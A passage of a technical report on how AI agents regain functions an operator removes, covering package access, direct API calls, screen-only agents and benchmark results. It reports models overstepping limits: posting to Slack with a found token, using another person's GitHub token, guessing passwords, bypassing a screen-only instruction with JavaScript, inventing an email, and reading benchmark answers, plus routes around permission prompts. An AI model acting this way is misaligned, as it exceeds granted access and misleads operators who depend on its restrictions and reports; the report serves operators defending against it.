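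Forbidding installs limits the agent to what it can write or find on the machine. The operator has to block the sources of packages as well as the installer, since an agent with a shell and an open network can download files in other ways. Some tasks then become impossible, and in others the agent may write its own code where it should have installed a package. One sample task in the benchmark that Singla and colleagues propose is to verify a cryptographic signature, and the benchmark classes a home-made implementation as unsafe.

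With preinstalled packages, the operator can choose and check each version in advance, and the agent doesn't need a registry while it works. But the operator has to predict what the agent will need and keep the packages up to date. The Yunjue results suggest that a modest collection can cover a wide range of questions, though a specialised scientific task may still need an unusual package. An agent can also use preinstalled libraries to rebuild a tool that has been taken away. For example, if a machine has a browser automation library for testing websites, an agent with network access already has most of what it needs to build a web fetcher.

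An operator can also separate installing packages from using them. Ouyang and colleagues ran Code2MCP in isolated environments and turned off outbound network access by default when testing the converted software. If a repository depended on an outside service, they allowed connections only to listed destinations. An operator could similarly install packages in an environment with no private data, save that environment, and disconnect it from the network before the agent starts work.

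A reviewed internal mirror is a server inside the organisation that offers only approved packages and versions. A request for an invented package name fails unless a reviewer has approved a package with that name. The agent has more choice than with a preinstalled set, but someone has to review new packages and updates, and the agent may have to wait. A mirror that automatically passes on everything in the public registry saves this work but provides no review. The operator also has to secure either kind of mirror, because both are network services. Before the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, agents without internet access reached it through a package service that OpenAI hosted for them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

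Open access takes the least work to set up and gives the agent the widest choice of software, but it also exposes the agent to every risk of public packages. Running the agent in a disposable container without credentials limits the damage that a malicious package can do. It does not make tool removal more effective, because the agent can still install and use a substitute inside the container.

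## When do agents call a web service directly in place of a missing tool?

Many agent tools mostly pass a request to a remote server and return its reply. The server takes these requests through an API (application programming interface), a set of web addresses and message formats for programs to use. An agent with a shell and a network connection can send the same request itself, often without installing anything. The request succeeds if the service is open to everyone or if the agent has a credential that the service accepts.

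### What the tool adds to the request

Suppose an agent has a tool that returns the weather forecast for a city. When the model calls it, the harness runs a short function that puts the location into a web address, attaches a key if the service requires one, sends the request and picks the useful fields out of the reply. Programmers call such a function a wrapper. An agent can write everything in it except the key in a few lines of code.

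If an operator removes an agent's forecast tool, the agent can call a weather service directly. The US National Weather Service, for example, has an API that needs no key. The agent sends one request to convert coordinates into a square on the service's map grid, and another to fetch the forecast for that square. The tool would have hidden the first step. An agent that did not learn these steps in training can read the API's public documentation, and if it gets a request wrong, the error message often identifies the mistake.

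Some wrappers also enforce limits. A shop might give its customer service agent a refund tool that rejects any amount over $100 before contacting the payment company. A direct request to the payment company bypasses this limit unless the company also enforces it on the shop's account. So if an operator removes the refund tool but leaves the payment key where the agent can read it, the agent may still be able to issue refunds, including ones over $100.

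A credential can also allow more actions than the tool that uses it. A tool that only reads support tickets may hold a token that can also close them. If the agent gets hold of the token, it can both read and close tickets by sending requests directly, which is more than it could do with the tool.

### Services that need no credential

Anyone can use GitHub's API to read the issues of a public repository, though people who haven't logged in get fewer requests per hour. Reading a private repository or opening a pull request requires a credential. If an operator removes the GitHub tools from an agent that has no GitHub credential, the agent can still read public projects through the API but can't change anything.

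Other services are harder to classify. Some are free but require a key, so the agent must either use one that somebody has already obtained or register for its own, which often involves an email address and a CAPTCHA. Some internal company services accept any request from the company's network, so an agent on an office machine can use them without a credential, although nobody outside the network can.

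To call an open service, an agent needs only network access, which it can still have after a web tool is removed or restricted. In its advice on limiting the addresses Claude Code can contact, Anthropic warns that "using WebFetch alone doesn't prevent network access". Even if an operator allows WebFetch only for a few approved domains, an agent that may use the shell can reach any address with an ordinary download program. Anthropic suggests also denying the common download programs, and adding the sandbox's network allowlist if the restriction has to hold. GitHub's list of what a shell command can do in Copilot CLI implies that shell access allows network access there too.

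The shell is also better suited to APIs than WebFetch. Many API requests send data to the service or carry a credential in a separate field, and WebFetch has no input for either. An operator who restricts only WebFetch therefore leaves the agent with the more capable of its two ways to use a web service.

### A Slack token in place of a search tool

The clearest documented case of a direct call that needed a credential is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Late in training, Anthropic let staff use several preliminary versions of the model and asked them to report anything concerning or surprising.

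In one incident, the model needed to search Anthropic's internal knowledge base to complete its task, but it had no tool for this. It found an authorisation token for Slack, the workplace messaging service, on the computer where it was running. Anthropic's Slack had a bot that answered questions using the knowledge base, so the model used the token to message the bot through a standard command-line program for web requests. The message went to a public channel from the Slack account of the person the model was working for.

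Of a tool's four parts (procedure, service, credential, and checks and log), the procedure was trivial to replace, because sending a Slack message takes a single web request. An agent can write code to search documents, but only those it already has access to. The model didn't need direct access to the knowledge base, because the bot had access and the model could reach the bot through Slack.

The outcome depended on the Slack token. Without it, Slack would have rejected the same request. Removing the command-line program would have made little difference, since a few lines of Python can send the request too. The token was for Slack, not the knowledge base, but a Slack bot with its own access to the knowledge base took questions there. If someone had checked that computer for knowledge base keys before withholding the search tool, they could have found none and wrongly concluded that the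 agent had no way in.

The substitute also left a misleading record. In Slack, the question appeared to come from an employee, and in a log of the agent's actions it would appear as a shell command.

Anthropic notes that the model's broad permissions on the computer were intentional. The model may therefore have broken no technical rule when it read the token, and Anthropic doesn't mention any instruction against using Slack. But permission to read files on a computer doesn't include permission to post under its owner's name, and Anthropic lists the incident as an example of the model acting irresponsibly. The incident is good evidence that a capable model may replace a tool it doesn't have, but weaker evidence about what the model would do if told not to search the knowledge base.

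It is also a single incident. Anthropic collected hundreds of observations from its staff but gives no rate for this kind of behaviour. Anthropic does not report what the bot answered, so the case shows how the model tried to get the function back but not how well the substitute worked. Overall, Anthropic found Opus 4.6 about as trustworthy in internal use as its predecessor, Opus 4.5.

### A GitHub token that belonged to someone else

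Anthropic describes a second incident with the same model. A user asked it to make a pull request on GitHub, but the model wasn't logged in. Instead of asking the user to log in, it searched for a credential, found a personal access token that someone had misplaced on an internal system, and used it. According to Anthropic, the model knew the token belonged to a different user.

This isn't reconstruction in the strict sense, because nobody had removed a tool. The model could send the request and lacked only the credential. But the case affects how much an operator can rely on a missing credential. To know whether removing a tool prevents an effect, an operator has to consider every key the agent could find, including keys on other systems it can reach, even those left there by mistake.

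When an agent uses another person's token, GitHub attributes its requests to that person's account, so a pull request appears under the name of someone who had nothing to do with it. The agent also gets that person's permissions, which may be broader than those of the user who set the task. In the Slack incident, by contrast, the token belonged to the user.

Most direct calls with a credential are probably less dramatic. A developer might give a coding agent a GitHub token so that it can push code. Depending on its permissions, the token may also work for commenting on issues or opening pull requests through GitHub's API. If an operator later removes the agent's GitHub tools, the agent doesn't have to search for a credential, because it was deliberately given one. Using the token would technically be the same kind of call as in the Slack incident, but whether it would be misconduct depends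 on why the operator removed the tools and what the agent knew about that.

### What a person would see

A permission prompt could stop such a call, but only if it appears at the right moment. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code runs common commands for reading and searching files without asking, so an agent could find a token before anyone has a chance to object. An operator can require a prompt for these commands. Otherwise, in Manual mode, the person is asked only when the agent tries to send the web request, and they have to notice that the command uses a credential the agent was not supposed to have.

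An agent may also come across a token while looking for something else. A rule that denies Claude Code access to a secrets file doesn't prevent this if a shell command searches the whole directory without naming the file. Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach is therefore safer than relying on a rule against reading them.

Approval settings for a dedicated tool don't carry over to direct calls either. An organisation can require Claude Code to ask a person before every use of a tool from a connector, which links Claude to an outside service. Claude Code then asks even in the mode that skips other permission prompts. But if the agent has another credential for the same service and sends the request from the shell, Claude Code applies its rules for shell commands instead. In the mode that skips prompts, the request may then go through without anyone seeing it.

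### Have these cases become rarer?

During internal testing, Anthropic also had an automated monitor check about 10% of Opus 4.6's actions in Claude Code. Besides the two incidents above, the monitor, with further analysis by another model, found occasional cases in which Opus 4.6 was aggressive in acquiring tokens. Anthropic doesn't say how many.

The behaviour appears again in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model announced in April. When the model lacked credentials for Slack or GitHub, it sometimes searched for them in the resources it could access. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (the separate responses a model generates as it works). That figure covers many kinds of restriction, so searches for credentials are only part of it. Anthropic also reports that, in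 several cases, earlier versions of the model gained access to resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026), the model got around restrictions less often than Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7, except for limits on network requests, which it got around about as often. This exception matters for direct calls because a network limit is the main way to keep an agent with a shell away from an open service. The worst incidents with Opus 4.8, including one in which an early version tried to guess a system's main password, were less concerning than those with Mythos Preview. However, Anthropic notes that its staff used Opus 4.8 on a smaller scale before release, which may explain the difference.

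Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, together with rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic calls this comparable to the rate for Mythos 5, another of its models. In one case, a service accidentally logged out an early version of Opus 5, and the model started guessing passwords. Anthropic concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task in these incidents and had no separate goal of its own.

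These reports don't show whether agents now search for credentials less often. They give no count for Opus 4.6, and the later figures are upper limits on a broader category, so two models that both stay under 0.01% could still differ a great deal. The comparison for Opus 4.8 does suggest an improvement, but it concerns restrictions in general. For the newer Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low. It did so because of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the change reveals little about credential searches in ordinary work.

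A rate per completion can also make the behaviour look rarer than it would be for an operator who has removed a tool. A long session may contain 200 completions, so at 0.01% per completion, up to 2% of such sessions would include an incident.

More importantly, in most completions the agent already has everything it needs and no reason to look for a credential. Let *q* be the share of completions in which the agent lacks access that its task requires, and *p* the probability that it then tries to get that access by improper means. If all incidents happen at such moments, the overall rate *r* is:

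*r* = *q* × *p*

With *r* below 0.01%, *p* depends heavily on *q*. If the agent lacks necessary access in one completion out of 100, *p* is below 1%. If it lacks access in only one out of 1,000, *p* could be almost 10%. These values of *q* are invented, and Anthropic doesn't publish real ones. It does say that Mythos Preview's attempts were most common when the model lacked the access it needed or when an outage or bug blocked its task. An operator who removes a tool that the agent needs increases *q*, and should expect more incidents than Anthropic's overall rate suggests even if *p* stays the same.

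## What do computer-use agents do when they are meant to use only the screen?

In most of the cases so far, the agent lacked a tool but still had a shell. An operator can instead give an agent a screen and no shell. A computer-use agent works through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, as a person would, so it can use programs that have no API. An operator might also expect the screen to limit the agent, since a person at the same screen can do only what the buttons and menus allow.

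Computer-use agents often use code instead of the screen. Code may be the better way to do the task, and using it breaks a rule only if someone has ruled it out, for example by telling the agent to use only the screen. Benchmark scores are mostly evidence about whether code works better. Evidence that agents break such rules has to come from tests in which someone restricted the use of code.

### Why code often takes fewer steps

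A computer-use agent works in the same loop as other agents, but its actions are clicks and typing, and the result of each one is a new screenshot.

An agent can misread an icon or click in the wrong place at any step, so longer tasks give it more chances to fail. If each action succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the agent never recovers from a mistake, then a task of *n* actions succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. At 98% per action, a task of 10 actions succeeds 82% of the time and a task of 50 actions only 36%. Real agents notice and correct some of their mistakes, so this calculation exaggerates the effect of task length.

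A script can replace many of these actions. One task in OSWorld, a benchmark for computer-use agents, is to fill every blank cell in a block of 120 spreadsheet cells with the value from the cell above. On the screen, the agent may have to copy and paste dozens of times, unless it finds a shortcut in the spreadsheet program. A short script can open the file and fill all the blanks in one run. The agent still has to look at the screen once to see which spreadsheet is open, because the task doesn't name the file.

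Clicking a button on a web page often makes the browser send a request to a server, and a program may be able to take a similar shortcut by sending that request itself. This is the same kind of direct call that an agent with a shell can make to replace a tool, but here it replaces clicks.

### How much of the work needs a screen?

OSWorld, a benchmark for computer use, has 361 tasks. In each, the agent gets an instruction and a virtual machine that runs Ubuntu Linux and has ordinary programs such as a browser and an image editor. In a 2025 review, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, a window for typing shell commands. In another 30%, the terminal and Python scripts can replace much of the intended screen use.

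These shares are estimates. One of the two reviewers classified every task, and the other checked a random sample. The shares describe what an agent could do, which may differ from what agents did. In some tasks, the user asks for the terminal. In one, for example, the user wants to close a frozen program from the command line. In others, such as installing an extension for a code editor, the user gives no preference. The benchmark's maintainers keep revising the tasks, so the shares may not hold for later versions.

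OSWorld checks only the machine's final state, so a high score may reflect skill at writing scripts more than at using the screen. Epoch AI notes that models with tools for running code scored considerably higher on the official leaderboard than models limited to the screen. The entries also differ in other ways, so we can't tell from the leaderboard how much of the gap comes from code.

An ablation in *CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives a more controlled comparison. The system has three agents. A planner divides the task and gives each part either to a programmer, which writes and runs scripts, or to a screen operator, which clicks and types. When one of them finishes, another model summarises its work, and the planner uses the summary and a new screenshot to choose the next step. The researchers tested the full system on OSWorld and then restricted it to either scripts or the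 screen.

| | Code only | Screen only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office programs (104 tasks) | 40.9% | 43.5% | 64.8% |
| Browser, email and media player (78) | 16.2% | 58.8% | 66.5% |
| Image and code editors (48) | 53.1% | 69.4% | 71.8% |
| Operating system (24) | 62.5% | 79.2% | 75.0% |
| Several programs together (101) | 29.6% | 35.7% | 47.9% |
| All tasks | 35.7% | 50.7% | 60.8% |
| Average steps | 1.14 | 11.20 | 10.15 |

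Code alone solved more than a third of the tasks, which is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that a terminal is enough for 15% and scripts are a large help in another 30%. Code alone did worst with browsers, email and media players. In office programs, code alone and the screen alone scored about the same, but the full system did much better than either, so many of its successes must have been on tasks that the screen-only version failed. Some of this may be because the planner can try one route after the other has failed.

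The difference in steps is so large partly because Song and colleagues count running a script as one step, however long the script is. The average for the code-only version also covers only the tasks it solved, which are likely to be the ones that suit code. The full system took about one step fewer than the screen-only version, so it evidently still did a lot of clicking.

Having both routes didn't always help. With a limit of 15 steps per task, CoAct-1 solved 39.8% of tasks, while a competing screen-only agent solved 42.4%. CoAct-1's planner has to choose between the routes, and when Song and colleagues replaced its model, OpenAI's o3, with the smaller o4-mini, the full system's score fell from 60.8% to 43.4%.

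All of these models date from early 2025, and current ones may have less trouble with screens. But researchers are still combining programs with visual control, and *Hybrid Computer Use* (October 2026) proposes a single interface for both.

CoAct-1 includes a programming agent by design, and OSWorld gives a script the same credit as a series of clicks, so using code here isn't evidence of misbehaviour. An operator who gives an agent both routes without stating a preference should expect it to use code for spreadsheets and files.

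### A desktop can include a shell

Epoch AI also saw some models write code and install software libraries during a task, even though their harness gave them no tool for running code. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4 was asked to collect contact details from a set of documents into an Excel table, it installed one Python library for spreadsheets and another for tables of data. Epoch AI did not count how often this happened, so these observations show only that some models do it.

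This is a form of reconstruction, because the agent regained a function that its harness did not offer. It could do so because a desktop usually includes a terminal, and an agent that can click and type can use any program on the desktop. In the test for whether removal prevents an effect, the set of remaining actions *A* contains everything the agent can do in every program it can open, including running shell commands if one of those programs is a terminal.

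An operator can't tell from a list of tools whether a computer-use agent can run code. Even if the list contains only a screenshot, a mouse and a keyboard, the operator still has to know what is installed on the machine and what each program can do.

But installing the libraries probably wasn't a breach. OSWorld accepts any method that produces the right result, and some of its tasks require a terminal. A missing tool is also weak evidence of what an operator wants. The operator may have left out the code tool to prevent scripts, or only because it didn't expect the agent to need it.

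### When the operator insists on the screen

An operator can have good reasons to require an agent to use only the screen. Suppose a shop asks an agent to check that customers can place orders on its website. The order button is broken, but the agent finds that it can send an order straight to the server. The order goes through and the agent reports success, even though customers still can't order through the website.

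A direct request may also skip the page's own checks, just as it can bypass a refund tool's limit. A person watching the screen may not see the request.

For the *System Card* of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested how its models behave when they can't complete a task through the screen, by editing the containers of computer-use tasks to make the intended solution impossible. For example, a user might ask the model to forward an email that isn't in the inbox. The model should then tell the user that the email is missing and ask what to do.

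Anthropic also planted an obviously unwanted shortcut in the containers, such as a hidden API or a credential that would get the model past a login page. Opus 4.6 was slightly less likely than Opus 4.5 to take such shortcuts.

Opus 4.6 was more likely than earlier models to find other ways to finish the task without asking. Anthropic calls this over-eagerness and measures it as the share of transcripts in which the model got around a problem with actions outside the task. Some of the system prompts in the test encouraged this behaviour and others discouraged it. Unlike earlier models, Opus 4.6 continued even when the system prompt actively discouraged it.

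In one of Anthropic's examples, Opus 4.6 was instructed to use only the graphical interface, but when a web interface was broken, it frequently ran JavaScript or used APIs that the site had exposed by accident. It did not need a shell, because a browser can run code and send requests itself.

This is much stronger evidence of a breach than the OSWorld results, because the model used a method that the instruction had ruled out. It is also a clearer case than the Slack incident, in which the model may have broken no explicit rule.

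The share of over-eager transcripts is weaker evidence about screen-only restrictions than this example, because it mixes several kinds of behaviour. In another example, Opus 4.6 could not find the email it was supposed to forward, so it wrote one based on invented information and sent it. In a third, a user asked it to tag an issue in a code repository that didn't exist, and it created both the repository and the issue. These actions were unauthorised, but a model could do either by clicking and typing, without switching from the screen to code. Anthropic does not report separately how often the model made that switch.

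Every task in this test was also impossible by design, so the result shows what Opus 4.6 tends to do when it can't reach the goal through the screen, but not how often it would abandon a working interface because code is quicker. That matters in practice because an operator who forbids code may be ruling out a faster route to the same result as well as a way around a broken page. These faster routes are common in OSWorld, but the benchmark doesn't forbid them. Testing how often a model takes a forbidden shortcut would require working interfaces, an available code route and an instruction not to use it.

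### Later models and a changed test

Anthropic ran the same test on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and found that it was even more over-eager by default than Opus 4.6. A system prompt discouraging the behaviour easily reduced it in Sonnet 4.6, while Opus 4.6 was harder to stop with instructions. A single score would not show this difference.

Sonnet 4.6 also behaved less consistently on a screen than in other settings. In small simulated tests, it completed spreadsheet tasks clearly connected to crimes such as human trafficking, although it would refuse such tasks without a graphical interface. It also refused some harmless requests, including one to work with personnel files for which the user had given it the password. A model's good behaviour in a shell may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour on a screen.

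In April 2026, Anthropic used an updated version of the over-eagerness test for Claude Mythos Preview. As before, the containers made the requested solution impossible, and the system prompts encouraged or discouraged workarounds. The new description doesn't mention the planted shortcuts, and Anthropic doesn't explain what else changed, so the results in this card can't be compared with those in the two earlier cards.

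In the new card, Mythos Preview was less likely than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to take unauthorised actions by default, and it responded better to prompts that discouraged them. An outside summary titled *Claude Opus 4.6* gives the rates under a neutral prompt as 24% for Opus 4.6 and 13.3% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic shows its results in a chart and doesn't state these numbers in the text, so they are best treated as approximate.

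Even the lower figure is more than a thousand times the 0.01% limit from Anthropic's internal monitoring, probably because the test blocks the agent in every task. This sets *q* to 1 in the formula *r* = *q* × *p*, so the measured rate is close to *p*. The test also counts whole transcripts, while the monitoring counts single completions, and it includes invented emails as well as attempts to get past restrictions. Still, the test's rates should be more informative than the monitoring figure for an operator whose agent regularly encounters broken pages.

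The improvement continued with Claude Opus 4.8 in May. Anthropic found that it showed less over-eager behaviour than any previous Claude model, whatever the system prompt, and that prompting could reduce this behaviour further. The Opus 4.8 card dates the test to the release of Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.6, which suggests that Anthropic regards the updated test as the start of a new series.

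There is reasonable evidence that newer Claude models improvise less when a task on the screen is impossible, but it is less clear that they have become better at staying on the screen. The main examples in the later cards are invented emails and newly created issues, neither of which requires code. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview's workarounds as generally similar in kind to those of earlier models, so they may include using JavaScript and exposed APIs. The overall rate of workarounds could fall even if the model used these just as often. All of these results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models.

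Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview's training found that the model sometimes responded to technical restrictions, as opposed to instructions, by increasing its own access. In some episodes, it reached a shell from a restricted graphical interface. An automated review of a sample of several hundred thousand transcripts flagged increases in access of all kinds in about 0.2% of training episodes. That amounts to hundreds of cases, though Anthropic doesn't say how many began on a screen. The rate comes from training and may not apply to the finished model. Prompts that asked the models to avoid such actions did not always work.

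## How good is the substitute?

A substitute can work and still be slower, more expensive or less reliable than the tool it replaces. If an agent finishes half as many tasks without its tool, the removal limits the agent even though every task is still possible. The test from the start of this report can't detect that limit, because *R* counts a route that works one time in fifty the same as one that always works.

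Success and cost can also move in opposite directions. If an attempt costs *c* on average and a share *s* of attempts succeed, then:

cost per solved task = *c* / *s*

An operator needs to know both the resources an agent uses per attempt and how much work it completes. An agent that gives up early uses few resources on each attempt, so it can look efficient while getting very little done.

### Android builds, where a shell was a poor substitute

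The clearest evidence that dedicated tools help comes from *Automating Android Build Repair* (Son, Ren and colleagues, 2025). Building an app means turning its source code and libraries into a program that a phone can run. Most Android projects do this with a program called Gradle, and the build often breaks. Son and colleagues collected 1,019 broken builds from the histories of 43 open-source apps. A later change had fixed each one, so they knew a repair was possible. They tested five setups, all using the model Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 184 of these builds.

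| Setup | What the model could do | Builds fixed at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant | Propose edits, given the error log and some files | 19–36% |
| Hierarchical agent | Analyse the problem and pass edits to the coding assistant | 28–38% |
| Gemini CLI without a shell | Explore, read and write files | 40–60% |
| Gemini CLI with a shell | The same, and run any command | 41–72% |
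| GradleFixer | Use the file tools and three build tools, but no shell | 78–84% |

GradleFixer fixed 81.4% of the failures, which were of three kinds: developers' mistakes, build settings that no longer matched the code, and faulty code from a language model.

One of GradleFixer's three tools runs the standard build, one runs any Gradle task, and one switches between Java versions. Each is a thin wrapper around a shell command and returns that command's raw output. An agent with only a shell did much worse than one with the tools, even though it could do everything they do.

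In a second experiment, Son and colleagues limited each attempt to 30 model calls and varied the tools. The agent fixed 70.7% of the builds with both the shell and the build tools, and 54.3% with the shell alone. This is the comparison closest to tool removal. Without the three build tools, which are simple wrappers, the agent fixed almost a quarter fewer builds. It did best with the build tools and no shell, fixing 74.0%, but that is only about six builds more than with both.

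Son and colleagues' explanation is that training data contains many common shell commands but few of the multi-step sequences that an Android build needs. The logs are consistent with this explanation. About a third of the shell agent's calls started a build or changed the Java version, which suggests that the model could identify the relevant operations. But it often applied them in the wrong order or context, and in the case studies it followed misleading logs or undid a correct fix. GradleFixer switched Java versions in only 0.6% of its calls.

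Telling the model the right commands helped only a little. Adding instructions for the build tasks to its prompt raised the shell agent's success rate from 54.3% to 58.9%. GPT-5-Mini showed the same pattern, with 41.5% for the shell alone, 44.1% for the shell with instructions and 59.6% for the build tools. GradleFixer still fixed 64.9% after the researchers replaced the tools' names with meaningless labels and masked the telling words in their descriptions, so the names and descriptions don't fully explain the tools' advantage. Son and colleagues think a short list of simple actions also keeps the model from taking irrelevant ones. They present both explanations as hypotheses, since they measured the agents' behaviour and not the model's reasoning.

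In the shell agent's worst category, repeated attempts did little to make up for the poor substitute. The agent fixed 40.9% of builds at the first attempt and 50% within four. If every build had been equally hard and the attempts independent, four attempts would have fixed about 88% (1 − 0.591⁴). The agent kept failing on the same builds, so for those builds, removing the tools came close to preventing a fix.

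GradleFixer's failed repairs also cost more than its successful ones. They averaged 27.5 model calls and 4.1 million input tokens (the units of text that providers charge for), compared with 10.6 calls and 1.1 million tokens for successes. An agent that fails more often because it lacks a tool will probably cost more as well. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with the build tools than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with a shell, so the right tools made up for a weaker model.

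### Shell-only agents on ordinary work

For more common tasks, the loss depends heavily on the model. Fan and colleagues took the file, search and web tools away from four models and also recorded what each attempt cost. In each cell below, the first figure is for the full set of tools and the second is for the shell alone.

| Model | Bug fixing: success | Bug fixing: cost | Terminal tasks: success | Terminal tasks: cost |
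|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% → 10.2% | $0.09 → $0.03 | 13.5% → 3.4% | $0.14 → $0.02 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% → 42.4% | $0.34 → $0.35 | 28.1% → 23.6% | $0.28 → $0.41 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% → 69.4% | $2.33 → $1.11 | 44.9% → 50.6% | $2.43 → $1.70 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% → 45.4% | $3.14 → $1.72 | 37.1% → 43.8% | $2.22 → $2.75 |

The smallest model cost less without the tools only because so many of its runs ended early. The middle one lost little accuracy but needed more turns, averaging 101 instead of 77 on bug fixing. For the largest, the shell was better on both counts, and the cost per solved bug fell from about $3.54 to $1.60. Removing this model's tools would have saved the operator money without restricting the agent.

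The effect of removing tools also depends on the task. Without its dedicated tools, Mistral did much worse at fixing bugs but somewhat better on the terminal tasks, although the improvement was not statistically significant. When it had all its tools, it already made 71.9% of its calls on the terminal tasks through the shell, compared with only 40.4% on bug fixing. Before removing a tool, an operator can check the agent's logs to see how often it uses that tool, because removing one it rarely uses is unlikely to hurt its performance.

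*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on office work, with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. One benchmark, TheAgentCompany, simulates a software company with a chat service, a file server and coworkers. The other, APEX-Agents, consists of tasks in banking, consulting and law. The researchers gave the models a catalogue of dedicated tools (60 for the first benchmark and 20 for the second), a shell, or both. In a fourth version, the models could write programs, but the programs could act only by calling tools in the catalogue.

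| Benchmark and model | Tools and shell | Shell only | Tools only | Programs limited to the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | 67.2% ($0.55) | 69.4% ($0.37) | 44.9% ($1.20) | 52.9% ($0.64) |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 66.3% ($0.60) | 67.1% ($0.56) | 45.3% ($0.66) | 45.1% ($0.54) |
| APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | 47.2% ($0.60) | 48.5% ($0.48) | 41.1% ($0.73) | 40.1% ($0.61) |
| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 45.5% ($0.42) | 44.6% ($0.40) | 39.8% ($0.52) | 37.8% ($0.48) |

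The percentages are average scores with credit for partly finished work, and the dollar amounts are the estimated cost of the model per task.

Taking the whole catalogue away from an agent with a shell made no detectable difference to its score. Averaged over both models, the score rose by 0.6 points on the first benchmark and 0.2 on the second, and the 95% intervals rule out a loss of more than about two points. The shell-only agent was also cheaper in all four cases, but it was slower on APEX-Agents. With Opus 4.8 it took 3.5 minutes per task instead of 3.0, and with GPT-5.5 it took 2.4 instead of 2.0.

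In another version, Mak and colleagues encouraged shell agents to save scripts for later tasks. The agents ran one script 122 times in place of the catalogue's file server tools, and several others replaced the chat tools. The script they used most, 254 times, extracted text from documents and had no direct counterpart in the catalogue. Saving scripts didn't raise the scores, and with GPT-5.5, reused scripts failed somewhat more often than newly written commands.

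The shell in this experiment could already reach the company's services, so the results don't show what happens when the removed tool was the only way to reach them. During development, some agents with a shell looked up answers in the benchmark's files instead of doing the work. Mak and colleagues blocked this before the runs they report, but a shell can inflate a score this way without being a good substitute for the tools.

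### Elaborate harnesses and strong models

*How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested how much a strong model gains from the rest of its harness, using 30 machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle. The paper's simple agent, Malena, works in one long session with file tools, a shell and a few helpers. The paper compared it with four published harnesses that add machinery such as search trees over possible solutions or teams of specialised agents. Every system had the same model, one graphics processor and 24 hours per competition.

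With GLM 5.2, Malena's solutions would have won a medal in 62.5% of the competitions, compared with 47.1%, 45.8%, 39.2% and 24.4% for the elaborate harnesses. With Kimi K3, Malena tied with the best of them at 60.0%. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, two of the harnesses scored higher than Malena (50.0% and 45.6% against 44.4%), but neither difference was statistically significant. Only the weakest model, Gemma 4 31B, clearly benefited from a more elaborate harness. With MLEvolve, it beat 42.9% of the human entries on average, compared with 32.4% with Malena.

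With GLM 5.2, the simple agent's model costs were about $12 per run, compared with about $2 for one of the elaborate harnesses, because a single long session sends its whole history to the model at every turn. Hardware cost more than either of these amounts.

This comparison mostly concerns ways of organising the work, so it is only indirect evidence about tool removal. But Brilliantov and colleagues also removed some of Malena's tools. Without the tools for running jobs in the background, the agent's medal rate was 62.1%, about the same as the 59.4% it achieved with them, perhaps partly because removing them also lifted a ten-minute limit on shell commands. When the researchers also removed a tool that reports the remaining time and the state of the hardware, the medal rate dropped to 50.6%.

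That second result is surprising, because the reporting tool should be easy to replace. The agent knew its time budget from the prompt and could read the clock with Python. Brilliantov and colleagues think the agent loses track of time without the tool. If so, the agent could have written a substitute but didn't realise how much it needed one. A tool can be useful partly because having it reminds the model to do something.

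### Does the gap shrink as models improve?

The substitute seems to be good enough for ordinary shell work. When the tools were removed from the three Nemotron models, bug-fixing scores fell 15 points for the smallest and 1.6 for the middle one, but rose 3.6 for the largest. In the ablation by Yang and colleagues, Claude Code and Codex CLI stayed within three points of their normal scores, and Mak and colleagues found no loss. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), mini-swe-agent's developers report a score above 74% on SWE-bench Verified with a shell as its only tool.

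However, the Nemotron models are different sizes within one family, so they don't show how successive generations compare. Mistral's large loss on bug fixing also suggests that skill with a shell is separate from general ability and probably depends on what the model practised in training.

It is less clear whether the gap also shrinks for unusual procedures. The Android results come from models released in 2025, and current models may need the build tools less. But if the gap exists because models have too few examples of these procedures to learn from, they could improve more slowly on them than on common commands.

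Equal benchmark scores don't make the shell an equal replacement. *Harness Engineering* points out that benchmarks give no credit for much of what production harnesses do, such as preventing destructive actions and recovering from errors. Mak and colleagues analyzed failures on TheAgentCompany and found that the agents with a shell most often failed by declaring a task finished without checking it.

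### When no general-purpose tool is left

In Mak and colleagues' experiment, an agent that kept its catalogue but lost the shell scored 24.1 points lower on TheAgentCompany and 5.9 points lower on APEX-Agents. With Opus 4.8 on TheAgentCompany, it also cost more than twice as much per task.

Letting the model write programs that could use only the catalogue did little to close the gap. Compared with calling the tools one at a time, it raised the average score by 3.5 points on one benchmark and lowered it by 1.5 on the other, a drop too small to distinguish from no change. Such a program can repeat and combine the permitted actions, but it can't add a new one. To rebuild a tool, an agent needs to run its code somewhere with wider access. Some of the gap on TheAgentCompany may exist because the researchers' catalogue doesn't cover everything the services can do.

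An agent in this position can tell the user what it lacks, stop with the work unfinished, or make something up. Making something up is the worst of the three, because the user may believe it. When the agents without a shell in Mak and colleagues' study failed on TheAgentCompany, it was mostly because they delivered incomplete work or ran into access problems.

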